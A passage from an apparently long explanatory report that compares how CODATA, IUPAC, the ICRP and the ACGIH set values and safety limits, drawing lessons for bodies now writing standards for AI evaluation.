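| Huazhong University, China, 2009 | 6.67349 ± 0.00018 | −4.5 |
| BIPM, 2014 | 6.67554 ± 0.00016 | +7.8 |
| University of California, Irvine, 2014 | 6.67435 ± 0.00013 | +0.4 |
| Huazhong University, 2018, first method | 6.674184 ± 0.000078 | −1.5 |
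| Huazhong University, 2018, second method | 6.674484 ± 0.000077 | +2.4 |
| JILA, Colorado, 2018 | 6.67260 ± 0.00025 | −6.8 |

If the uncertainties were right, a distance of more than 3 would be very rare, but four of these ten are well beyond that. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, recalculated the fit for all sixteen experiments and found a chi-squared of 195.7 for 15 degrees of freedom, which gives a Birge ratio of 3.6. The task group used a slightly larger factor, 3.9, which is needed to bring the 2014 BIPM residual below 2. Without the factor, the fit would give an uncertainty of about 0.00004, and users would be far too confident in the result.

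Removing the worst result, the 2014 BIPM measurement, would not have resolved the disagreement. When Kumar removed it, the Birge ratio was still 3.1, and the value of G fell by about 0.00007, half its recommended uncertainty. The task group even kept six experiments that barely affected the mean, because it wanted the value to reflect all of the data.

Multiplying every uncertainty by a common factor penalises careful and careless laboratories alike. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) describes this as a common complaint about uniform penalties, and proposes sorting the results into clusters with different amounts of hidden error. That seems fairer, but the sorting depends largely on how close each result is to the others, and a result can be far from the rest and still be right. Kumar compared several simple ways of widening the uncertainties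 and found that a common multiplier fitted the sixteen results best, though only modestly better than adding a fixed amount to each uncertainty.

The better remedy is to find the error. Stephan Schlamminger's team at NIST spent ten years repeating the French experiment with BIPM's own torsion balance. To avoid steering the result towards the French one, Schlamminger had a colleague subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. He was about to open the envelope in 2022 when he realised that the team had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he waited another two years. In April 2026 NIST announced a result of 6.67387, about one part in 4,000 below the French value. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the uncertainty as 0.00038.

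The new value agrees with CODATA's, but it doesn't explain why the same balance gave a higher answer in France. The next adjustment will accept data until 31 December 2026, according to CODATA's *Mission and objectives*. If the task group added the NIST result to the other sixteen, the recommended value would fall by about 0.000004. If it replaced the 2014 result with the new one, the value would fall by nearly twenty times as much. That decision is delicate because Terry Quinn, who led the French measurements, and David Newell, who co-wrote the NIST paper, were both members of the task group for the 2022 list.

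### A recommended value that moved too far

Widening the uncertainties helps only with errors that make experiments disagree. In 1990, Taylor and Cohen checked the 1986 list against newer, much more precise results and found that the values had moved by less than twice their stated uncertainties. That is a fairly good record, but some later values have done worse.

The 2018 list gave the inverse of the fine-structure constant as 137.035999084, with an uncertainty of 21 in the last two digits. The 2022 list gave 137.035999177, a change of 4.4 times the uncertainty stated in 2018. If that uncertainty had been realistic, a change this large would have been extremely unlikely.

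The value moved because two new experiments received most of the weight in 2022. One measured the electron's magnetism, and the other measured the recoil of rubidium atoms. The rubidium measurement had about a third of the uncertainty of the caesium experiment, which had been the best of its kind. The rubidium team had published an earlier result in 2011. While improving the apparatus, it found previously unrecognised errors in the old experiment, and the new result differed from the old one by about 3 parts in a billion.

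The rubidium and caesium measurements still disagree, so the task group multiplied the experiments' uncertainties by 2.5. As a result, the stated uncertainty of the constant hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, even though the new experiments were much more precise. Anyone who relied on the 2018 uncertainty would have been misled, but the task group corrected the value at the next adjustment and published its reasons.

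### What the method needs

The method needs several independent experiments. BIPM's two measurements of G, which used essentially the same set-up, differ by only 0.00005. If they had been the only ones, the calculation would have given 6.67555 ± 0.00014 with no sign of a problem. That result exceeds today's recommended value by about nine times its own uncertainty. The disagreement emerged only because other laboratories used different equipment, including swinging balances, hanging weights and clouds of falling atoms. AI evaluators rarely have even two measurements of the same thing.

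Laboratories also have to publish their methods in detail. The task group accepts preprints, but it needs to see how each team arrived at its uncertainty and which errors two experiments might share. Publication lets outsiders check the work too. NIST's announcement described its results with copper and sapphire masses as virtually identical, but Kumar used the published tables to show that the team's four sets of measurements scatter nearly three times as much as their stated uncertainties allow. The tables suggested a possible cause, a small constant twist that differs between the two ways of running the balance. Schlamminger's team or another laboratory can now test for it.

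Finally, the quantity has to be the same everywhere. As far as physicists know, G has one value throughout the universe, so if two careful laboratories get different answers, at least one has made a mistake. The acceleration due to gravity, by contrast, is about 9.8 m/s² on the Earth's surface and 1.62 m/s² on the Moon. A committee could put both figures into the same formula and widen their uncertainties until they agreed, but the average would describe neither place. Statistics alone cannot show whether the laboratories measured the same thing. Even the atomic weights of some elements depend on where the sample came from, so chemists cannot always assume that different laboratories measured the same value.

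## How did IUPAC settle disputes between rival laboratories?

Chemists everywhere use IUPAC's table of atomic weights, although the weights vary from sample to sample. IUPAC also makes the final decision on the names of elements. Its committees agreed on a scale for atomic weights fairly easily around 1960, but American, Soviet (later Russian) and German laboratories argued about the names of elements 104 to 109 until 1997.

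### How IUPAC makes a recommendation

A task group usually drafts an IUPAC standard. Under the procedure in IUPAC (2006), the group can publish a technical report or a recommendation. Recommendations cover terminology, nomenclature, symbols and conventions, and they go out for worldwide comment before publication.

Before IUPAC publishes a draft, outside experts review it, up to fifteen of them for a recommendation. A committee on terminology also checks that the draft fits IUPAC's existing terms and symbols. The public then has about five months to comment, according to IUPAC (2025), but an older IUPAC procedure allowed eight. Anyone may send suggestions to the authors, who make the final revisions. IUPAC then publishes the text in its journal, *Pure and Applied Chemistry*.

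Element names needed more approvals. In the 1990s a commission on inorganic nomenclature chose them, and three other bodies had to confirm its choice: the terminology committee, IUPAC's Bureau and finally the Council, where national members' delegates vote. A Council seat is cheap; France's dues were US$35,000, according to a 2021 presentation hosted by SYRTE, a laboratory at the Paris Observatory.

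### Two scales for atomic weight

An element's atomic weight is the average mass of its atoms relative to a fixed reference, and chemists use it to convert grams of a substance into numbers of atoms. Chemists chose oxygen as the reference and set its atomic weight at 16. Hydrogen, the lightest element, seemed the logical choice, but oxygen was more practical in the laboratory, according to Physics Today.

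Physicists and chemists came to use different scales for atomic weight once physicists could weigh isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. Physicists gave the value 16 to the most common oxygen isotope, oxygen-16, while chemists kept it for the natural mixture of oxygen isotopes, which is slightly heavier. The chemists' unit was also slightly imprecise, because the mixture varies by about 15 parts per million between natural sources, as Kohman, Mattauch and Wapstra (1959) noted in *C12 as a basis for a unified scale of nuclidic masses and atomic weights*.

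Scientists converted between the chemists' and physicists' atomic weight scales with a factor of 1.000275. In 1953 the international commission on atomic weights, IUPAC's oldest body, favored fixing the chemists' scale by a formal definition. According to Physics Today, the discussion revived the idea of a single shared scale, which had never had much support.

Scientists suggested several isotopes as the new reference, including helium-4, fluorine-19 and oxygen-18, before settling on carbon-12, with its mass set at exactly 12. This lowered the chemists' atomic weights by 43 parts per million, whereas adopting the physicists' scale would have raised them by 275. The physicists' values fell by more, 318 parts per million, but physicists kept a reference based on a single isotope.

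The commission recommended carbon-12 in 1959, and both IUPAC and its physics counterpart, IUPAP, adopted it, according to *New Scale of Nuclidic Masses and Atomic Weights*. In its own history, the commission, now known as CIAAW, credits Josef Mattauch with persuading the physicists and Edward Wichers with persuading the chemists.

Agreeing on a scale was easier because neither side had made a mistake. Both scales worked, a single multiplication converted any old value, and no laboratory's reputation depended on the result. The two professions found it harder to agree on a name for the quantity. According to *'Atomic weight'*, a history of the term, the physicists' commission chose "atomic mass" in 1963, and its IUPAC counterpart planned to follow. Chemists still publish their values as "standard atomic weights".

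### Why carbon has a range

Chemists had known for decades that some atomic weights vary. In 1914 they measured 206.4 for lead from uranium samples and 208.4 for lead from a thorium mineral. They treated lead as a special case because radioactive decay produces it. Then researchers found variations in oxygen and carbon too. The commission attached a range of ±0.003 to sulfur's atomic weight in 1951 and listed ranges for six elements in 1961, according to an IUPAC history.

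In December 2010 IUPAC went further and replaced the single values of ten elements with intervals, as Nanowerk (2010) reported. Carbon's entry changed from 12.0107, with an uncertainty of about 0.0008, to [12.0096; 12.0116]. Scientific American's *Mass Migration* explained that the interval describes a real difference between substances, so a better instrument won't narrow it, whereas the old uncertainty had seemed like something better measurement might reduce. CODATA's widened uncertainties, by contrast, allow for errors in measuring a constant that should have only one value.

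Some users still need a single value, especially in trade, where the buyer may not know where a sample came from. IUPAC also published single values for these users, typically less precise than the old ones.

The commission could confidently publish intervals because chemists knew why samples differed and could measure the isotopes responsible. A range around unexplained differences might have hidden a mistake. An AI evaluator whose scores vary between tests would need a similar explanation before attributing the variation to the model.

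### Who made element 104?

Transfermium elements are those heavier than fermium, element 100. Physicists make them by firing atoms at a target, and the products often decay within seconds. There can be very little evidence for a new element. In 1982, a laboratory in Darmstadt, West Germany, identified element 109 from a single atom.

Laboratories at Berkeley in California and Dubna, near Moscow, had been competing to discover new elements since the early 1960s. Norman Greenwood, a British chemist who later helped to judge their claims, called it a "bitter cold-war dispute". It involved personal and national pride and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, according to Greenwood (1997), in *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111*. Each laboratory used its own names, so element 104 was rutherfordium at Berkeley and kurchatovium at Dubna.

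In 1974, IUPAC and IUPAP first tried to settle the dispute over who had discovered the elements beyond 103, with a group of three experts from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and three from elsewhere. The group was supposed to get the two laboratories to repeat the experiments in front of each other's representatives, but it never met. *Status of the Translawrencium Elements* (Holden, 1985) reported that IUPAC's nomenclature commission still could not decide who had discovered these elements.

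The unions then set up the Transfermium Working Group. Its nine members came from Britain, France, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and none came from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany. They agreed to write the criteria for a discovery before judging the claims.

For the first stage they visited all three laboratories and spent about half of each visit with the scientists there. They also tried out draft criteria on old cases, many of them claims that had later turned out to be wrong. The laboratories then reviewed the text, which Wapstra (1991) prepared for publication as *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element*. (Wapstra had also co-written the 1959 carbon-12 proposal.)

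The criteria define discovery as showing "beyond reasonable doubt" that a nucleus with a new atomic number existed long enough to acquire electrons. The unions had asked for conditions that every claim must satisfy, but the group decided no such list would work. It thought an element's characteristic X-rays were perhaps the only uncontentious proof. Neutral experts would have to weigh other evidence in combination. The group preferred confirmation by another laboratory using a different technique, but it would waive this if the data were exceptionally good and repeating the experiment would be an unreasonable burden.

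In the second stage, the members worked on their own and contacted the laboratories only with factual questions. They reviewed the published papers on each element and wrote a "discovery profile" that assessed each important step. IUPAC's *Discovery of the transfermium elements* (1993) divided the credit for elements 103, 104 and 105 between Berkeley and Dubna. It credited 106 to Berkeley and its partners at Livermore, and 107, 109 and most of 108 to Darmstadt.

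### Berkeley's objection

*Responses on 'Discovery of the transfermium elements'* (Ghiorso, Seaborg and colleagues, 1993) contains replies from all three laboratories. Dubna thought the Transfermium Working Group had undervalued some of Dubna's papers, but wrote that it was obliged to respect the decision because it had cooperated. Darmstadt accepted the conclusions, although it still believed it had discovered element 108. Albert Ghiorso and Glenn Seaborg, replying for Berkeley, called the report "riddled with errors of omission and commission".

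Ghiorso and Seaborg's main complaint concerned element 104. Dubna had announced it in 1964 based on a radioactive signal with a half-life of 0.3 seconds. It later revised the figure to 0.1 seconds, then 0.08, then 0.028, and the original signal turned out not to exist. The working group credited Dubna for a different experiment, from 1969. Ghiorso and Seaborg objected that the Dubna scientists hadn't known at the time what they were observing, and that the group had relied on its own calculations and an unpublished document to uphold their claim.

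Greenwood's account gives the scientific case for Dubna, whose chemists had fired neon at plutonium, turned the products into chlorides within a fraction of a second and passed them down a hot tube. Element 104 should form a chloride that evaporates easily, as zirconium does, but the elements just before it do not. Neon and plutonium cannot combine to make anything heavier than element 104. Whatever came through the tube and split apart was therefore element 104, even if Dubna had its half-life wrong. Ghiorso and Seaborg thought lighter nuclei could have produced the signal.

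The working group declined to answer the scientific points one by one. It replied that it had sent each laboratory a list of the papers it knew of and invited additions, and that nothing Berkeley now mentioned would have changed its judgement. That is a good answer to the charge of missing papers, but it doesn't address whether scientists can discover something they have misidentified, on which experts could reasonably differ.

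### The names of 1994

The working group had no say over element names and hoped the laboratories would propose them jointly. Darmstadt and Dubna agreed, but Berkeley and Dubna could not. IUPAC's nomenclature commission therefore met in Hungary on 31 August 1994, with twenty voting members from twelve countries.

The commission voted 16 to 4 that no element should be named after a living person, according to IUPAC (1994). This ruled out seaborgium, Berkeley's name for element 106, because Seaborg was alive. The commission moved the name rutherfordium from element 104 to 106 and called 104 dubnium. It also moved hahnium, Berkeley's name for 105, to one of Darmstadt's elements. Each name on the final list received at least 18 of the 20 votes.

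| Element | Laboratories' names | IUPAC, 1994 | American Chemical Society, 1995 | IUPAC, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | rutherfordium (Berkeley), kurchatovium (Dubna) | dubnium | rutherfordium | rutherfordium |
| 105 | hahnium (Berkeley), nielsbohrium (Dubna) | joliotium | hahnium | dubnium |
| 106 | seaborgium (Berkeley) | rutherfordium | seaborgium | seaborgium |
| 107 | nielsbohrium (Darmstadt) | bohrium | nielsbohrium | bohrium |
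| 108 | hassium (Darmstadt) | hahnium | hassium | hassium |
| 109 | meitnerium (Darmstadt) | meitnerium | meitnerium | meitnerium |

The Berkeley laboratory's director said that nobody had ever questioned the right of acknowledged discoverers to name an element. Anthony Arduengo, one of five Americans on the commission, disagreed. The laboratory quoted him as saying that discoverers only "have a right to suggest a name".

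IUPAC had also skipped its own procedure by publishing the names as definitive without the usual months of public comment, as Yarris (1995) pointed out in *Element 106 name change being reconsidered*. Yarris wrote for the Berkeley laboratory, but IUPAC later acknowledged criticism of how it had handled the names.

### A national society refuses

In November 1994 the American Chemical Society's nomenclature committee rejected IUPAC's names for elements 104 to 108 and backed those of the American and German discoverers (*Heavy-element nomenclature*, Chemical & Engineering News, 1994). The society could put the names it preferred into use because it publishes journals and runs CAS, which indexes the chemical literature. Its publications adopted its own list in 1995, according to CAS. By early 1997 five versions of the periodic table were in circulation, Browne (1997) reported in the New York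 Times.

In 1995 IUPAC made the 1994 names provisional and asked for comments. Few chemists outside the field replied, and most of those who did saw no problem with naming an element after a living person, according to IUPAC (1997). The commission dropped its rule against doing so and restored the name seaborgium. For element 107 it consulted the Danish national member, which preferred bohrium to nielsbohrium.

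The commission named element 105 after Dubna because the laboratory there had played a key role in developing the methods behind several of these elements, and because element names had already honoured Berkeley more than once. This was an argument about sharing the honours fairly, since the working group had found that both laboratories deserved credit for 104 and 105. IUPAC hoped that people would accept the list as a "fair compromise". Browne described "back-room bickering and bargaining", and quoted the head of the American delegation saying that there were still some unnamed elements "to play with".

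The Council approved the names on 30 August 1997 by 64 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions (IUPAC press release, 1997). In the release, IUPAC said that its recommendations have no legal force but that people normally treat them as authoritative. The American society accepted the list within weeks. It had to change only two of its six names, whereas IUPAC had changed four of the six it proposed in 1994.

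### Criteria, bargaining and what was at stake

The criteria narrowed the dispute. Two laboratories accepted findings that they partly disagreed with, and even Berkeley agreed with those on elements 103 and 106. The group could reach its findings because the laboratories had published their experiments, sometimes only in internal reports, and answered its questions. The laboratories had also reviewed the criteria before anyone knew who would win, which helped. But the findings gave the commission no way to choose a name for an element with two discoverers, and they did not stop the American society from using its own names.

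IUPAC changed its procedure afterwards. Under the rules in Koppenol (2002), *Naming of New Elements*, a joint group of chemists and physicists first confirms the discovery, and then IUPAC invites the discoverers to propose a name. *On the discovery of new elements* reports that the unions decided in 2016 to revise the discovery criteria as well, because laboratories were replacing the methods those criteria described. The new criteria still aren't a checklist, according to Chemistry World.

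An AI developer that submitted a model to a similar panel would have more to lose than the laboratories did. The laboratories had a strong reason to publish their evidence, because they were competing for credit and couldn't get it otherwise. A developer whose unreleased model is found to be good at cyberattacks may have to delay the product or add safeguards that customers dislike, which gives it a reason to keep the result private or dispute the test. Berkeley kept its accelerator running after losing the name hahnium, yet even that dispute took 23 years from the first committee to the final vote.

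Developers would probably find it easier to agree on shared vocabulary, since a definition of "attempt" or "success" need not delay anyone's product. Agreement would be harder if a contract or law attached consequences to those terms. A company would then care a great deal whether its model's three successes in ten counted as "solving" a test, and a large one could publish under its own definitions, as the American Chemical Society did.

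## Have private scientific bodies set safety limits that governments adopted?

Governments have adopted safety limits set by private scientific bodies at least twice on a large scale. Most countries' radiation laws follow the recommendations of a British-registered charity, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). In 1971 the United States wrote into federal law a list of workplace exposure limits from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association.

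Unlike CODATA and IUPAC, both bodies had to decide how much risk people should accept, as well as estimate how large the risk was.

### A charity that recommends dose limits

The ICRP began in 1928, when a congress of radiologists in Stockholm set up a committee to protect people who worked with X-rays and radium. It is now a charity based in Ottawa, with about 350 experts from some 40 countries, according to ICRP's *Governance*. Task groups draft its reports, and a board called the Main Commission approves each one before publication.

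Members of the Main Commission serve four-year terms. The Commission elects its own members and replaces three to five of them after each term, according to the encyclopedia entry *International Commission on Radiological Protection*. Governments therefore have no vote on who joins. National scientific societies, which vote in IUPAC's Council, have no vote here either.

Between 2016 and 2020, 79% of the commission's regular income came from voluntary contributions by organisations with an interest in radiation protection, and the rest came from sales of its publications. The ICRP says donors have to accept that they cannot influence its work programme or choice of members. Its experts are unpaid, and it has only five full-time employees.

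### Measuring a risk and accepting it

The ICRP's system has three principles. Justification means that any decision to expose people to radiation must do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping doses, and the number of people exposed, as low as reasonably achievable once economic and social factors are taken into account. American regulators call this ALARA. Dose limits cap what any one person may receive. For workers the limit is 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. For the public it is 1 mSv a year. Most people receive two or three mSv a year from natural background radiation, which the limits don't cover.

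For some kinds of harm, a committee can set a limit largely from the data. Radiation burns the skin only above a certain dose, so a limit set safely below that dose should prevent all such burns. Setting a limit for cancer is harder. Under the linear no-threshold model, which the ICRP uses, every extra unit of dose adds the same amount of risk, however small the total dose. If the model is right, no limit above zero removes the risk, and someone has to choose how much risk to allow.

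The commission's rounded estimate is that one sievert (1,000 mSv) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. A year spent exactly at each limit would then add:

worker: 0.020 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000

member of the public: 0.001 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

Better studies could correct the 5% figure, but they could not show that 1 in 1,000 is the right risk for a worker, or that a worker may bear twenty times as much as someone who lives next door to the plant. The good arguments for that difference are about fairness. For example, workers are paid, trained and monitored, while the neighbours include children.

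The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar judgement in 1991, when it set its limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. The comparison relies on most workers receiving far less than the limit. Someone who thought those other industries too dangerous would have no reason to accept the limit. The ICRP acknowledges that its system rests on both science and "value judgements", which take account of ethics, experience and what society expects.

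### The dispute over low doses

Much of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs. The ICRP, quoted by the NRC, reports that the survivors' cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (here roughly 100 mSv). Below that, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect. All the annual limits above are in this range, where researchers can barely detect the cancer risk that the limits are meant to control.

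Suppose that 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv. Under the linear model, about 50 of them would die of cancer as a result. About 20,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 126 in either direction. For the extra deaths to reach twice the size of the chance variation, researchers would have to follow about 2.6 million people until they died. At 1 mSv each, they would need 256 million. Even then, they would have to know the natural cancer rate exactly, and the exposed people would have to smoke no more than anyone else.

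Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA, so small doses may do proportionally less harm than large ones, or no harm at all. Some also argue that small doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions based on these arguments. The petitioners asked it to double the annual limit for workers to 100 mSv and to raise the public limit to the same level, a hundredfold increase.

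The NRC refused in 2021. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis and noted that no authoritative national or international scientific advisory body supported it as a basis for regulation. The ICRP claims less than its critics sometimes imply. It accepts that population studies cannot generally show whether a few tens of millisieverts raise the risk of cancer, and in 1977 it warned that the true risk at low doses might be lower than the linear assumption suggests. The critics are right that nobody has observed the risk at the lowest doses, but they have not produced a curve that fits the evidence better, and failing to detect 50 deaths among 20,000 does not show that they didn't happen.

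### How a recommendation becomes law

No country has to follow the ICRP. Its recommendations usually reach national law through intergovernmental bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its Basic Safety Standards heavily on them, and the International Labour Organization refers to them in its guidance on a radiation protection convention. National regulators then write the binding rules. By the ICRP's own account, legislation in most countries follows its recommendations closely.

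The United States has been slower and more selective. It adopted most of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations in 1991. By then the ICRP was cutting its limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The NRC kept its limit at 50, citing its regulatory experience. Its staff proposed closer alignment in 2008, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to consider a lower limit for workers. In 2016 the agency abandoned the whole update. Most commenters had doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. An American worker can therefore legally receive two and a half times the ICRP's average limit every year, and the ICRP can only publish advice.

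### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump challenged the linear model and ALARA more directly by ordering the NRC to reconsider both. He wanted to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order described the linear model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). It also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, which in their simplest form would only require a company to show that doses stayed below a fixed number.

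The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the rule would be the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991 if it became final. Yet the NRC kept the linear model, because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to regulate by. It also rejected a system based only on determinate limits, which would require a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. According to an analysis the agency cited, any such threshold could not be higher than 10 mSv, far below the 50 mSv that workers may receive in a year.

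The agency proposed to delete ALARA instead. Companies would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses as far as is reasonable, but they would have to take specified precautions as doses rose past set levels below the limit. The NRC argued that nobody could say when a company had done enough under ALARA, so companies had often kept cutting tiny doses "without a reasonable stopping point", sometimes at great cost.

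The agency itself estimates savings of only about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, though it said it could not quantify every benefit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected little change at existing large reactors and thought the companies designing small new ones would gain most (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

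The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* criticizes the proposal. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) also warns that people who live near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC replies that the dose limits are not changing. The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let companies apply for higher public limits case by case. The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA from the rules for its own reactors, and the NRC's final rules were due in November 2026, according to the AIP.

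So far, the order has affected the value judgement more than the science. Despite considerable political pressure, the NRC would not declare that a safe dose exists. It proposed instead to change how much effort companies must make to reduce a small and uncertain risk, a question that elected governments may reasonably answer differently from a committee of experts. The government no longer wanted to use the ICRP's principle in its old form, but it still wanted to be seen as complying with it, and the agency argued at some length that its new approach would count as optimisation under the international standards.

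### Workplace limits that became American law

Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has no formal ties to the US government. Its first members were federal, state and local officials, but academics and industry consultants soon joined. From 1946, one of its committees published a yearly list of what it came to call threshold limit values. Each is a concentration of a substance in the air to which the committee believes nearly all workers can be exposed repeatedly without harm. Authorities in West Germany, Britain, Japan and many other countries relied on the list.

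The United States had no federal regulation of hazards in general industry until 1971. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which Congress passed in 1970, created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which needed hundreds of limits at once. Nearly all of the committee's 1968 list became enforceable law.

For example, the committee's limit for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, was 500 parts per million. In the mid-1960s the committee proposed lowering it to 50 parts per million, largely because of animal tests by Theodore Torkelson of Dow Chemical, a major producer. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, then met 50 company representatives and heard that the proposed limit might be too low. Torkelson, who had himself recommended the lower limit in 1961, suggested waiting for more experience. The committee put off the change, so 500 became the federal limit.

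In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed similar tumours at 50 parts per million (ppm). OSHA cut its limit to 1 ppm that year. The industry met the new limit and was soon growing again. The committee, on which Torkelson now had primary responsibility for vinyl chloride, changed its own limit to 5 ppm in 1977.

### The 1988 study

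Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, investigated how often companies had supplied the evidence for such limits. They read the committee's published justification for every chemical on its 1986 list, fewer than 600. When a justification cited an unpublished company report, letter or conversation, they judged whether that source had been important to the limit. They acknowledged that they could not apply rigid criteria and that other experts would have produced slightly different lists.

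They found that unpublished company information had been important for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15, together more than a sixth of the list. They looked for the originals in government files and asked the ACGIH and 17 companies for them, mostly through a state health department, but obtained far less than half of the material. Some of it was never written down because companies had passed it on by telephone. The ACGIH's board also refused to let them see the committee's recent minutes.

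The evidence they did obtain was often weak. The committee had cited many years of experience in the rubber industry as evidence that zinc stearate dust was harmless. When asked, the company behind the statement replied that there had been no organised study of its workers. On 1 April 1968, a DuPont hygienist reported on two lead compounds used in petrol, saying that workers exposed to more than the limit had almost normal levels of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the report. Six months before the meeting, the lead industry's leading medical expert had told Stokinger that he would not risk exposing men to even the existing level.

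Company employees also did much of the committee's work. During the 1970s, Torkelson and a colleague from DuPont were primarily responsible for reviewing their own employers' major products. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who retired from the committee in 1975, complained that industry representatives often recommended "a TLV much above the action levels used in their own plants".

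The ACGIH answered that these men were consultants and did not officially vote. That is a weak defence, since whoever drafts a limit and selects the evidence for it has great influence without a vote. Stokinger had made a better defence in 1969, arguing that only industry could test its own products. Government toxicologists had little access to factories, and university departments depended on companies for research money. If the committee had refused company data, it could have said almost nothing about many chemicals. But the companies chose what to share. In *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) reproduced a 1966 DuPont memo that called it particularly important to report data "where Du Pont feels that the TLV presently is too low".

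The 1988 study measured how much the committee depended on companies, not how many of its limits were wrong, and a figure from an unpublished letter may still be accurate. The detailed case histories show that some limits were far too high, but the authors chose chemicals of special importance, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was.

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits more directly by going back to the human studies that the committee had cited in 1976. They extracted 158 pairs of figures, each giving an exposure and the share of people it had harmed. Only a minority of the studies had found no ill effects at or below the limits. The limits corresponded poorly to the harm but closely to the exposures in the factories studied, which suggests that the committee had often set limits at levels that industry could already achieve.

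The committee published written operating procedures in 1989, and the ACGIH now describes its values as based on health alone. It advises governments not to adopt them as law without separately considering factors such as cost and feasibility. OSHA tried to update its legal limits in 1989, again using the ACGIH's list. It left out 42 substances for which the government's own research institute had recommended limits, solely because the committee had set none. A federal court struck down the update in 1992, so many American workplace limits still date from the 1968 list.

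### What protected trust and what damaged it

Neither of the two bodies gave outsiders a say in choosing its members, so the selection process explains little of the difference. The ACGIH erred by letting people judge their own employers' products, with no policy on conflicts of interest. The physicists and chemists who judged the claims to new elements had avoided this by excluding members from the three countries whose laboratories were competing.

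Money had a fairly indirect effect. The ICRP also depends on donors with a stake in its work, though it publishes its accounts and the condition it sets for donors. The ACGIH's committee had about $30,000 a year in the 1980s, most of which went on travel and hotels. Its unpaid members had to review hundreds of chemicals with whatever help their employers provided. They could not commission tests, so they used the companies' results.

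That dependence on private data probably did the most damage. Governments paid for the research on the bomb survivors and the researchers published it, so anyone who dislikes the linear model can try to fit another curve. Nobody outside the companies could do the same for most of the 104 chemicals. An AI standards body would start closer to the ACGIH's position, because developers hold much of the evidence about their own models. It would also lack an equivalent of the radiation curve, because no one knows how many more real attacks would follow if a model completed a simulated attack six times in ten instead of three.

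The two bodies also differed in how they presented their numbers. In 1948 the ACGIH's committee acknowledged that it weighed workers' health against the cost to industry, but the word "threshold" suggested that science had found a safe level. Manufacturers facing lawsuits used the limits to argue that they could not have foreseen any harm. Castleman and Ziem preferred the practice in Norway, where the authorities held that reviewing the evidence should ideally be scientific, but that choosing a limit was political. They wanted workers to have a substantial say in the limit because workers would be breathing the air.

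## Who writes standards for AI evaluation now, and what have they agreed?

The bodies now writing standards for AI evaluation have mostly worked on vocabulary, test methods and reporting rather than safety limits. Government institutes do much of this work. They have agreed on a lot of advice about how to run a test carefully, but not on a test that everyone should run. The nearest thing to a shared safety test comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Its test measures how chatbots respond to harmful requests, a small part of what AI safety evaluations cover.

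### The Network after its change of name

When the Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, they took "safety" and "institutes" out of its name. The UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and it linked the Network's work mainly to public trust and AI adoption. The members still test for danger, as AISI's cyber ranges show. But a group that only discusses measurement doesn't need to agree on what is safe enough, which probably makes cooperation easier for ten members with quite different AI policies.

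AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out what the members agreed. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, and describe their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the test. They should choose whether to estimate a model's best or typical performance, check transcripts for errors, and report each evaluation separately with its uncertainty. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists, and tests should account for different languages and cultures.

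Probably no evaluator would object to any of this, so the open questions are more informative. The members and the companies they consulted had not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real-world harm. They were also unsure what to test first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. They thought report templates could be useful but did not agree on how flexible to make them. That last disagreement is a little discouraging, because a reporting format doesn't require anyone to change how they test and so ought to be one of the easiest standards to agree on.

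By July, three institutes had published their own answers to some of these questions, and AISI summarises them. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except about material such as biological or cyber test sets and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). France's advised evaluators to start from the decision that a test will inform, and to try tests that need few resources before deciding whether a thorough one is worthwhile. Singapore's discussed how to test whole systems. Each paper gives one institute's view, so none of them settles the question for the Network.

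### Guidance for third-party evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators who use tests that others built and that software can grade, often with another language model as the judge.

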